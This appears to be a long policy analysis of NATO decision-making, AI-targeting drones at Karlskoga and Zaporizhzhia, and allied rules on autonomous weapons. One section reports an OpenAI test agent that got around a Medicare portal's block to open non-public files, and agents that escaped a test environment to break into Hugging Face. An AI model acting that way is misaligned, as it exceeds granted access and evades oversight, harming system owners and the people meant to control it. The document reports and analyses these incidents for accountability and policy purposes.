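*How NATO can regain initiative on its eastern flank* (2026), published in The Strategist by an Australian policy institute, attributes the alliance's slowness to making decisions during each crisis. Article 4 consultations require consensus, and by the time 32 governments agree, Russia has moved on. The article proposes that allies agree in advance on thresholds that automatically trigger a proportionate response. For example, allies might send more fighter jets after repeated airspace violations without further debate. A permanent operations cell would assess incidents and start responses within hours. Russia would then know that each provocation would have consequences, and would have less reason to try another.

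The strongest part of this case is its point that a government may readily promise reinforcements but hesitate months later, when it has to send its own pilots. For similar reasons, governments in the new air defence mission now decide in advance what pilots may shoot at.

Governments object that a predefined response commits them before they know the facts. At present, each ally can refuse when the question reaches the Council. Under an automatic rule, an ally would give up its veto when it agreed to the threshold, and could object later only by publicly breaking with the other allies. The Strategist's article concedes that NATO is reluctant to delegate authority and that fixed triggers could cause escalation in ambiguous situations.

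The Baltic incidents show how ambiguous an airspace violation can be. The article treats unidentified drones in Baltic airspace as Russian provocations, but it appeared ten days after the Romanian F-16 shot down one that was probably Ukrainian. In May, people in Latgale, in eastern Latvia, received nine air warnings, four of them within three days. In most cases, either nobody confirmed a drone or the drone soon left. Under a rule that counted violations, NATO might have punished Russia for Ukraine's navigation errors or for a false alarm. Russia could also have exploited the rule by jamming a few Ukrainian drones so that they strayed into Latvia whenever it wanted NATO to move its fighters there.

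These dangers are tolerable if the response is to send more aircraft, which can fly home if the trigger was a mistake, but much harder to accept if the response is to fire. Rutte rejected calls to shoot down every Russian plane that enters allied airspace, because he wanted commanders to be sure first that it posed a threat. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister at the time, thought a state should simply shoot down any drone that does not belong to it. Taken literally, his rule would have required Estonia to shoot at the Romanian air force's drones as well as Russia's.

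The Atlantic Council's *NATO allies need a plan for addressing threats below the threshold* (2026) proposes a looser arrangement, in which NATO acts as a hub where willing states prepare responses together. Its premise is that NATO's founding treaty gives the alliance no obvious role against attacks too small to count as armed attacks. Joining would be voluntary, but a state that stayed out should expect no help if it were attacked. This avoids committing unwilling governments in advance, but makes the response depend on which states choose to take part. It would also be awkward to apply to drones, which can cross from a participating state into a non-participating one within a few minutes.

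## Drones that chose their own target, 2026

The Ukrainian drones that strayed into the Baltic states had probably lost their way. In two other events of 2026, people launched a drone and left its software to pick the target. A Swedish drone picked its target this way on a test range in January. A Russian drone appears to have done the same on 6 July in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where it missed the target and killed three civilians. Unlike the earlier incidents, these two involved AI in the current sense, in the form of software trained to recognise objects in camera images.

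### The demonstration at Karlskoga

BAE Systems Bofors, a Swedish arms manufacturer, is developing a cheap loitering munition, a drone that searches an area for a target, in a programme called ALMA. Scaleout Systems, a company founded by Uppsala University researchers, supplied the software for the programme's demonstration at Karlskoga. The drone found several objects on the snow-covered range and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320.

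People had drawn the map the drone worked from and set the limits of the mission, and one of them pressed a button to start it. Nobody approved the attack on that particular vehicle. A pilot stood by with a continuous connection and could have stopped it, but never had to intervene.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a flight at −18 °C with no network connection and no operator in the loop. This was more likely the demonstration with BAE than a separate test, because Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, mentions the same temperature when discussing that demonstration in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*. Tom's Hardware, however, treats the flight as a separate test. The accounts are compatible if the organisers kept a link for safety and the software did not use it. BAE's release on the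 event does not mention the strike, so the details come from Scaleout and the press.

ALMA is BAE's own programme and NATO has ordered nothing, so headlines that called this a NATO drone overstated the alliance's part. Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) explains that DIANA, NATO's accelerator for new defence technology, selected Scaleout in February 2025 for a different project, a reconnaissance one called Federated Aerial Intelligence for Recon. The company received €100,000, training and access to test sites. Nordic Defence Sector's *How the industrial giants will scale up* describes ALMA as a concept and quotes a Bofors director as saying that new systems in general need safety processes before the Swedish forces receive them.

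### How the software picks a target

Engineers first train a vision model on images of the objects it should find. For its test, Scaleout lists a missile launcher vehicle, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. An armoured engineering vehicle is not on that list, so it may have stood in for one of them. In flight, a small onboard computer runs the model on about 30 camera images a second and records a category, a box and a confidence level for each object the model recognises. This takes about 30 milliseconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second moves 60 centimetres.

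The software estimates an object's distance from how large it looks. If a vehicle is three metres high and spans 30 pixels in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it is 100 metres away (1,000 × 3 ÷ 30). If the model misclassifies it as a type four metres high, the estimate becomes 133 metres, so a wrong label also produces a wrong position. Scaleout reports that averaging over many images brought its estimates to within one or two metres.

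The software then scores every detected object with a weighted formula whose criteria people can set for each mission. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the formula multiplies an object's importance by the model's confidence, and that a launcher has an importance of 10 and a radar vehicle 6. A radar vehicle recognised with 90% confidence scores 5.4 and a launcher recognised with 60% confidence scores 6, so the drone attacks the launcher. A commander who preferred the surer target would have to change the weights or raise the minimum confidence before take-off.

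The drone keeps scoring objects throughout the flight. If something with a higher score comes into view, the drone can switch to it without human approval. If it loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and looks again. A commander who authorises an attack in advance must therefore accept an attack on any object on the list, including those the commander did not expect to be there. The score reflects only what engineers built into it, so a crowd beside a launcher does not change the launcher's score unless they trained the model to recognise people and gave it a rule about them.

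A drone also needs a way to find its position, and jamming can block satellite navigation. It can instead compare its camera images with stored images of the ground, a technique called terrain matching. People can then confine its search to a chosen area even when the drone has no contact with anyone.

Weapons that pick their own targets are older than this software. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, searches for radar signals and attacks whatever emits them. Few civilian objects emit signals like those of an air-defence radar, but software that uses a camera can be trained to recognise fuel tanks or lorries, which civilians use every day.

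### Last-stage guidance

With most AI-guided drones in Ukraine, an operator watching the video chooses and marks the target, and software steers the drone for the last seconds, even if jamming has cut the link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry tested drones that had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that the ministry said a person makes the decision to use the technology, and that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year.

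With last-stage guidance, a person has seen the object and specifically authorised an attack on it. The software may still lose that object or hit something else, but it does not choose among several targets. Jamming explains much of the appeal of drones that find their own targets, because they need no link to an operator, while last-stage guidance requires a working link until the target is in view.

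The two kinds may have the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in their software. An officer who inspected an ally's drone on the runway could not tell which kind it was.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. None was transmitting radio signals. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, one failed to get round a building near the station and exploded against its wall. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, were fatally injured. *The New York Times* published its investigation of the strike on 24 August, and the other press accounts rely on it.

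Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators concluded that operators had sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software had then selected a target there, most likely the propane tanks. They found cameras in the drones but no antennas for contact with an operator. They also found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that sell from $249 and belong to the same product family as the one in Scaleout's test. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own.

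The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering, but as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone on a fixed, programmed route doesn't need an antenna either. The case that the drone chose its own target therefore depends on what its computer contained. The computer was unencrypted, and the Ukrainians say they found terrain images on it and code listing the categories of object the drone had been trained to attack, including propane tanks.

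It is less clear which drone that computer came from. According to Rzeczpospolita, the American reporters saw modules in two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* describes Nvidia computers in wreckage from the petrol station and other sites. If the readable code came from another aircraft, the conclusion about the drone that killed three people is inferred from similar drones. Even code from that drone would show only what it could attack. To learn what it selected on 6 July, investigators would need a log of that flight. The point of impact is little help because the drone missed.

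The investigators also belong to one side in the war. But they let foreign reporters see the hardware, and the signs they describe are consistent with each other, so software probably made the final choice. It is a reasonable guess that it chose the propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. In Rzeczpospolita's version, she said this applied only if the findings were confirmed.

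Newsbeast reports Bondar's view that such technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation, although the headline of Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) could suggest that no person was involved. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, the Ukrainian officer who commands the city's air defence, said that machines were making the decisions to strike. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described a pre-programmed tool that had been trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. Minaiev is right about the final step, when the drone selected one object among those in view. Kushnikov's description is more useful for establishing responsibility because it draws attention to the people who chose which objects it would track.

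### What people decided, and when

| Decision | Last-stage guidance | Karlskoga | Zaporizhzhia, as investigators describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to attack | Operator, during the flight | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| What kind of object | Operator, during the flight | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Which object | Operator, from the video | Software | Software |
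| When to attack | Operator, to within seconds | Software | Software |
| Whether to call it off | Operator, until the link fails | Pilot on standby | Nobody |

Neither drone is known to have acted against its orders. The Swedish drone attacked an object that its mission allowed, on the range where people had sent it. The Russian orders are not public, but the drone seems to have gone to the place its operators chose and searched for what its engineers had trained it to find. It hit an apartment building because it flew badly, but that does not make the attack unauthorised, just as a shell that falls short was still fired with authority. Both drones acted on advance authorisation, and nobody specifically authorised either attack.

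An inquiry into the deaths in Zaporizhzhia should therefore start with the people who planned the attack. They sent explosives to a petrol station in a city, apparently chose propane tanks as a target, and used a drone that could not reliably fly round a building. A human pilot with the same orders might have killed the same three people, but could also have seen the building in the way, or the people sheltering beside it, and turned back. At Kunduz, the American aircrew suggested a low pass to scatter the crowd, and Colonel Klein refused. The Russian drone had no link through which anyone could have raised such a doubt.

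Several minutes would also have passed between the last human decision and the explosion. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes more than eight minutes to cover the 14 kilometres from the front line, and its crew would have launched it from further back. A forecourt that was empty at launch could be full of people when the drone arrived.

Hellander told TechRadar that operating without a connection is a matter of resilience, while operating without human authority is a policy, legal and ethical decision. The distinction is sound, but once the link is lost, human authority consists only of the instructions people gave before launch. Nobody can correct those instructions if they are wrong or circumstances change.

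### What an allied commander would need to know

Suppose Sweden lends drones of this kind to a NATO brigade in Latvia and places them under the brigade commander's operational control. The commander did not train their software, so he depends on Sweden to tell him what the drones will attack.

The commander would need the list of object categories, and test results from conditions like those in Latvia. Hellander remarks in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* that a model trained in a desert will not work well in a city, and Scaleout accepts that camouflage and unfamiliar targets reduce accuracy. The commander would learn more from seeing which errors the model makes than from its average error rate, because mistaking a milk tanker for a launcher does harm that mistaking a radar vehicle for one may not.

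Those results apply only to the version tested. Under Scaleout's scheme, each ground station trains the model on what its own battalion has seen. The system then combines the changes and sends the new model to every unit, so sightings by a battalion in Norway could change what a drone in Latvia recognises. SOFF, the Swedish defence industry's association, adds that models can be tailored to individual units, so two drones of the same type might rank the same vehicles differently. Hellander says that an operator approves a new model before use, but his company's article advertises updates that reach whole swarms "without manual intervention". If that operator is Swedish, Sweden could alter the drones the day after the commander authorised their use. The commander should insist on approving each version, or at least on having time to withdraw authorisation. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*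 promises a record of every version, which would let the commander check for changes.

The commander would also have to find out how strictly the drone keeps to its limits. A drone that stores its target's last position and follows the target could pursue a launcher out of the permitted area. The software must give priority to either the boundary or the pursuit. If the pursuit has priority, the drone will exceed its authority while working as designed. The authorisation should expire at a set time, so that the drone does not keep searching after friendly troops have moved in.

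Hellander says that a drone that loses its link follows a failsafe approved in advance, which may be to continue a limited task, return, hold its position or land. Sweden and the commander might choose different failsafes, since a drone that lands could fall into enemy hands and one that continues could kill somebody. Army Technology reports that a strike system Sweden has bought can be made to self-destruct remotely, but only if the signal reaches the drone. To restrict a drone that is out of contact, the Swedish officer who holds the red card would have to use it before launch, by refusing a category, an area or a time of day.

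If something went wrong, the commander would need to know what the drone had detected and why it had chosen its target. Scaleout's software records each detection on board and sends the record when a link is available. If jamming blocks the link until a one-way drone explodes, the only copy is lost. Ukrainian specialists could read the Russian module because it was unencrypted. A careful ally would encrypt its own modules, so the commander should settle beforehand who holds the key and whether investigators from another country may use it.

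## An OpenAI agent on an Australian government website, 2026

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent that the American company OpenAI was testing opened non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in many steps and chooses each step itself. The case is civilian, and Australia is not in NATO, although it has been a treaty ally of the United States since 1951. The case matters for an alliance because a system from one ally acted outside its authority on another ally's government computers, and OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell that government.

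The agent was a company's internal prototype without the safeguards usual in public models, not a fielded military system, so its conduct cannot show how often military AI exceeds its authority. No usable failure rate exists even for OpenAI's own agents. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had failed to protect the public and had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But OpenAI has run its agents billions of times, and outsiders cannot tell how many failures its checks have missed.

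### From a research task to a break-in

OpenAI had asked the agent to find information about public spending on medicine. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes the task as part of an internal test, while CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes it as part of the model's training. In either case, OpenAI was developing its model and probably had little use for the spending figures.

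The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It then turned to a portal where researchers look up aggregate Medicare statistics. The portal blocked some of its requests, but the agent got around the block. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

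OpenAI said that the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that a review had found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister and defence minister, called the impact relatively minor and said that the agents' dealings with three other Australian sites, including the institute's, appeared entirely normal. His second statement is hard to reconcile with the failed attempt on the institute, unless he was referring only to what the agents had obtained there. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government sites.

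The company commander who found her bridge destroyed was free to use the ford because her orders did not rule it out. The agent also found a way around an obstacle, but its obstacle was a limit on what it was allowed to do. OpenAI says that its models "took actions we did not intend". Even if OpenAI had intended those actions, only Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, could have authorised anyone to open those files. An allied commander is in the same position if a machine under his control enters another member state's network.

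### Ninety-two days to the prime minister's office

On 23 November the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which allow a fairly exact timeline. The dates below are in Australian time, so the break-in falls on 19 June.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
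| From that record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to somebody reading it | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| From the first reading to confirmation and the portal's shutdown | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| From the shutdown to the prime minister's office | 15 to 19 September | 4 days |

More than half of the delay came before OpenAI had noticed anything. The company began reviewing its agents' past activity only after some of them escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, an intrusion described in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, acknowledged to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that Australia might never have learned of the break-in without that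 review.

OpenAI said it spent the next month "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon told the committee that the company had wanted to understand more before it spoke to those affected. He conceded that its response "was not good enough" and said it had learned to inform people even with partial information. Wanting to know more first was reasonable, since an early warning can be wrong and can send investigators after the wrong fault. But the portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI recorded the weakness, and anyone else could have found the same way in during that time. A two-line warning on 12 August would have let Services Australia take the portal down while OpenAI kept checking.

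The message eventually went to an inbox for public tip-offs that staff checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). Services Australia then rated the incident "low" in impact. A briefing for the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, repeated that rating and stated that the breach had no regulatory implications, but eight weeks later Albanese announced a new regulator in response to the breach.

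The impact rating was fair if impact means the harm done by the loss of data, but it didn't take into account who had broken in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests that this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, which is why the prime minister needed to know about it. Armed forces that grade incidents by damage would make the same mistake if a drone left its permitted area but hit nothing. A rule requiring a report whenever a machine exceeded its authority would cover both cases.

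### The questions of a military inquiry

A board of inquiry into a weapon that fired without orders would start with a few basic questions. The public record on the Medicare agent contains answers to some of them.

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| What task had OpenAI set? | Research on public medical spending |
| What limits had it set? | Unpublished, though OpenAI says it did not intend what happened |
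| Who supervised the agent? | No name or post |
| Who could stop it? | OpenAI, presumably, and Services Australia by closing the portal, but neither knew |
| Whom did OpenAI have to tell? | Nobody, because notification was at its discretion |
| How soon? | No deadline |

The missing supervisor is the most serious gap. A board would want to know whether somebody was watching the agent and overlooked the break-in, or whether OpenAI had assigned nobody to watch. The 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident suggest that nobody was assigned, as does the company's admission, reported by NPR, that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If so, a board would look at whoever decided to run so many agents with so little supervision, rather than at one person's performance, much as Hawley looked past the Patriot crews to the people who had trained them.

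Services Australia could stop the agent quickly, but only once it knew about the intrusion. It took the portal offline 34 minutes after it had informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. Its own systems had not detected the intrusion, and Albanese asked the investigators to find out why. An officer who supervises an autonomous weapon likewise needs some signal that it has exceeded its limits, or he won't know when to stop it.

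OpenAI's technical records may eventually show which test the agent was running and what the company had permitted it to do. The legal question would still be open, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a legal registry of AI agents. The paper argues that current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. Its definition of an agent includes autonomous drones and weapons.

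Blycha and colleagues also argue that someone can be blamed for harm done by a machine nobody could predict, because negligence depends on whether a person should have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. Since reports of agents exceeding their instructions are now public, anyone who deploys one ought to expect that it may do so, and accepts its unpredictability as part of the risk. This weakens Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap, at least in civil law. The foreseeability argument is more persuasive for an agent deployed today than for one tested in June, before the Hugging Face intrusion, though OpenAI's researchers evidently saw a need for closer monitoring. It is also of little help to a criminal prosecutor who has to prove intent.

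### What an allied force already has

Allied forces place liaison officers in one another's headquarters so that urgent news goes to a known person whose job is to pass it on. With such an officer, OpenAI's email would not have waited a day and a half in a public inbox, and the news might have reached the prime minister's office one or two days after the email was sent instead of nine. The officer could not have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI itself did not know about the incident.

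Contact between senior people is a poor substitute for a liaison officer. Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in early September, about a week before the formal notification, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a compilation of other outlets' reports. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident about three weeks before the meeting, but it is unclear whether Altman knew of it. A liaison officer with orders to report such incidents would have had less discretion, although he too can pass on only what his own side tells him. In 2024, the crew of the frigate Hessen queried their allies and still learned nothing about the American drone.

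Military reporting chains respond faster than Australia's civilian process did, at least when an explosion makes the incident obvious. At Kunduz, NATO investigators arrived the same day, but their reports are still secret. The Australian process was more open. A company executive answered questions in a televised hearing, and a senator's request made the government's emails public.

The 1951 agreement on visiting forces would be hard to apply even between two NATO members. When a government's civilian property is damaged, an arbitrator decides liability and cost. The claimant would have to persuade the arbitrator that reading a file damages it, and that an agent running on a server in California belongs to a visiting force. If the files belonged to the host's armed forces, the claim would probably fail, because the allies have largely waived claims against each other for damage to military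 property in the course of NATO duties. An ally whose network another ally's agent had entered might therefore be entitled only to an apology, such as the one OpenAI made publicly to Australians.

### A duty to notify

Albanese's government set up a rapid review and on 10 November accepted all 18 of its recommendations. Albanese said these included requiring AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by an AI system that nobody intended. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays The Guardian, instead reports a recommendation that the government consider such a duty, with set deadlines. The government plans to bring a bill to parliament in 2027 and to create a regulator that can impose penalties. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic have told the parliamentary committee that they would welcome a legal duty to report.

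Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the 46 recommendations in the committee's final report, which was out by late November. They include clear reporting deadlines and independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to a company's systems. The committee also wants to stop regulators from using certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, though regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found. This addresses an incentive to withhold evidence that the 1951 agreement leaves in place, since a state that hands over its drone's logs may have to pay more. The drawback is that a company that promptly reports a serious failure could escape a penalty it deserves. The protection still looks worthwhile for an ally that needs to close a hole in its defences the same day.

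None of this is law yet, and nobody has faced prosecution over the June break-in. HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that the agent had broken no current law. Unauthorised access to a computer is an offence in Australia, but generally only if a person knew that the access was unauthorised. The review therefore proposed that officials consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm, which could apply to a developer who had not taken reasonable measures to stop a model from acting harmfully.

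That offence resembles command responsibility but does not require a subordinate to have committed a crime. A developer charged with it would be judged on his own precautions. If a state applied the same idea to its armed forces, the Spanish officer with the stray drone could face a charge that the existing rule does not allow. He would have a defence if he had taken reasonable care.

The reporting duty, as the Australian government describes it, would bind AI companies. It might not cover an allied army testing its own agent, and Australia and the United States have not since agreed to notify each other of unauthorised AI acts. NATO members are not necessarily further ahead. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in the United Kingdom's safeguards. The Society for Computers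 & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* adds that the gap extends to near misses. The agent's failed attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, shortly before it broke into the Medicare portal, would have counted as a near miss.

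## The eastern-flank drone network and the allies' differing rules

Under the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative (EFDI), NATO allies plan to connect their systems along the alliance's border with Russia and Belarus so that a sensor in one country can trigger a weapon in another. The initiative's first part, a defence against drones, should begin working in 2027. The allies have made progress on how their machines will exchange data, but they have published no agreement on when a machine in the network may fire without a person's approval.

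### From a kill chain to a kill web

US Army Europe and Africa began developing the concept after General Chris Donahue took command in December 2024. Lieutenant Colonel Sam Rosenberg, who led the work, explained the reasoning in an interview with Manea (2026). Planners expect Russia to be able to threaten NATO in force within about two years after the fighting in Ukraine ends. In 2022 Russia assembled between 150,000 and 190,000 soldiers on Ukraine's borders under cover of exercises, and NATO would need much longer to assemble a comparable force. The initiative would therefore use machines to meet an invasion first and keep soldiers back until the odds had improved.

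Rosenberg describes an uncrewed zone with three layers. In the first, sensors in the air and on the ground find and track Russian forces. In the second, cheap attack drones disrupt those forces. In the third, long-range weapons destroy what remains. The zone would cover 3,500 kilometres of border, according to TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders*. C4ISRNET's *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around autonomous zone* (2026) reports that the network would connect thousands of sensors and weapons, including cameras, microphones that detect drones, and uncrewed ground vehicles.

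Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to destroying it a kill chain. In the older form, a drone reported a target to headquarters, analysts checked it, and headquarters sent down a firing order. NATO wants to replace this with a "kill web", a phrase that recurs in internal documents leaked to the German newspaper BILD. According to the summary of those documents in The Next Web's *NATO is building an AI ‘Kill Web’ to stop a Russian attack*, every member's data would go into one shared picture. Software from the American company Palantir would compare a drone's sighting with satellite images, radar and ground sensors. A commander would then pick a weapon according to its range and the target's value. If one part of the web failed, another would take over.

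The web also multiplies the combinations of national rules. Its first phase covers Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria. If each of these eight states can detect targets for the other seven, there are 56 pairings in which one state's sensor directs another state's weapon, and the two governments may disagree about what should happen between detecting a target and firing on it.

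### What exists so far

TechRadar calls the initiative "a fully fledged operation", but the officers building it describe something much less complete.

| Element | Status |
|---|---|
| MEROPS, a system of drones that intercept other drones | Deployed in Poland and Romania |
| Ground vehicles, counter-drone equipment and data links | Trials in Lithuania (September 2025), Finland (December 2025) and Latvia (May 2026) |
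| Shared data system, or "data backbone" | "In design and development" in May 2026 |
| One state's sensor directing another state's weapon | First test planned for the end of 2026 |
| Counter-drone network in eight states | Initial operational capability expected in 2027 |
| The three-layer uncrewed zone | Concept, with its size still under study |

The two entries on sharing data come from Brigadier Chris Gent, who is responsible for integration at NATO's Allied Land Command and spoke to Rozouvan in *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test*. *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year* (Adamowski, 2026) gives the date for the counter-drone network. Initial operational capability means that the first users can operate a system in a basic form, so much of the border may still lack the network in 2027.

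The work has progressed since May. Engineers from 12 allied countries are learning to build national nodes for the data system, according to myportal.gr's *Το ΝΑΤΟ χτίζει αντι-drone τείχος από τη Φινλανδία μέχρι τη Μαύρη Θάλασσα*, which relays a December report in Defense News. In Romania, a team of five connected three different sensors to the national control centre in about four days, which is fast for military equipment. But the sensors fed only one country's headquarters, so nobody had to decide which country's rules would apply to a shot.

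### Who decides what the network strikes

According to TechRadar, officials say human operators will make the final decision on whether a drone can strike a target. Major Ben Schiff, the US Army officer who manages the data system, said that humans decide what a drone does but don't have to fly it, because "we don't have a million pilots".

His words are consistent with humans authorising each strike individually or giving advance authorisation, as they did at Karlskoga. Either way, humans could be said to decide what the drone does.

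Other officers' remarks suggest the matter is open. Gent told C4ISRNET that one remaining hurdle is the different permissions NATO nations give for autonomous sensors to fire weapons. Those permissions would differ little if a person had to approve every strike. Rosenberg listed "autonomy authorities" among the remaining technology gaps, next to resistance to jamming, and called the whole group "solvable engineering and policy problems". Engineers can make software apply almost any firing rule, but governments have to choose the rule, and Gent's comment suggests they have not all chosen the same one.

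A lack of pilots is also a poor argument for letting drones fire without approval, since approving a shot takes far less time than flying a mission. On one night in May 2026, Russia launched 232 drones at Ukraine, according to DroneXL (2026). If each drone took 20 seconds to review, one operator could review them all in 77 minutes, and eight could keep up even if all the drones arrived within ten minutes. Approving each shot would be much harder in an invasion with thousands of moving targets, where jamming cut operators' links to many of their own drones.

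### What NATO has agreed

NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use for AI in defence in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Five of them match principles that the US Department of Defense had adopted in 2020, and NATO added lawfulness. NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024.

Two of the principles directly concern who may let a machine fire. Under the principle of responsibility and accountability, states must use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and "clear human responsibility shall apply". NATO does not specify which human, or whether that person must act before each shot. The governability principle requires suitable interaction between people and the system, and the ability to switch the system off if it behaves in unintended ways. An operator can have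 an off switch whether or not the weapon needs approval to fire. Traceability, another of the principles, would help a later inquiry but doesn't determine what the weapon may do.

Two allies could therefore follow all six principles and still have opposite rules. One might require an operator to approve every shot, while the other might let supervised weapons fire automatically inside a marked area.

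The alliance's Autonomy Implementation Plan applies the principles to autonomous systems. In the published summary, NATO says it wants allies to be able to deploy "systems of systems" together and "effectively manage different levels of autonomy". This aim comes closest to the problem of conflicting rules, but the summary does not define the levels or explain whose permission prevails when allies differ. The plan gives a Data and AI Review Board a role in applying the principles. It also commits NATO to guiding principles that states agreed in Geneva in 2019, one of which calls for weapons to operate within a responsible chain of human command. A contingent serving under NATO has two such chains, one national and one allied.

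NATO does not require its members to follow a single body of law. Hill, NATO's legal adviser until February 2020, explains in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* that the alliance expects each state in an operation to act lawfully under the rules that bind that state. This practice has worked reasonably well for ships, aircraft and battalions, because each belongs to one country and acts under that country's rules, but a kill web divides the work of firing a single shot among several countries.

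Hill also expected speed to cause trouble, because allies might think that faster decisions evaded the North Atlantic Council's political control or overrode consensus, and might then turn against military AI. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, also published in 2020, argued that AI would strain the way alliances decide whether to use force by leaving leaders less time.

### What four allies have published

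The national policies of the larger allies are also mostly statements of principle.

| State | Published standard | Approval of every shot |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Not required |
| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Not required |
| Germany | No lethal weapons entirely outside human control | Not stated |
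| France | Sufficient human control, with human command responsible | Not stated |

The American wording comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise the judgement it describes. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against objects arriving too fast or in too large a number are exempt from this approval, and much of a counter-drone network could fall under that exemption. American policy may become even more permissive. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that the United States is pushing for fully autonomous AI-guided weapons, although a senior special operations officer urged care.

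Britain's position is unsettled. Its defence ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, treats limits that people set in advance as one possible form of human involvement. A 2024 ministry publication requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion. In June 2026 Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported that British officials were considering whether to lift requirements that humans always choose targets. The published policy contains no such requirement, so the officials may have been discussing a stricter working rule. The report does not establish that British forces have changed their practice.

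*The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) cites Germany's 2021 coalition agreement, which rejected lethal weapons that operate entirely without human control and promised to seek an international ban. The government that wrote the agreement left office in 2025, so it is weak evidence of current policy. But Germany took a similar position in Geneva in 2022, in a joint paper with six other states, all now NATO members. They proposed to ban weapons that work completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest.

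France was one of those states. Hill lists the three principles of its 2019 strategy as respect for international law, sufficient human control and the responsibility of human command. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions, within limits that commanders set.

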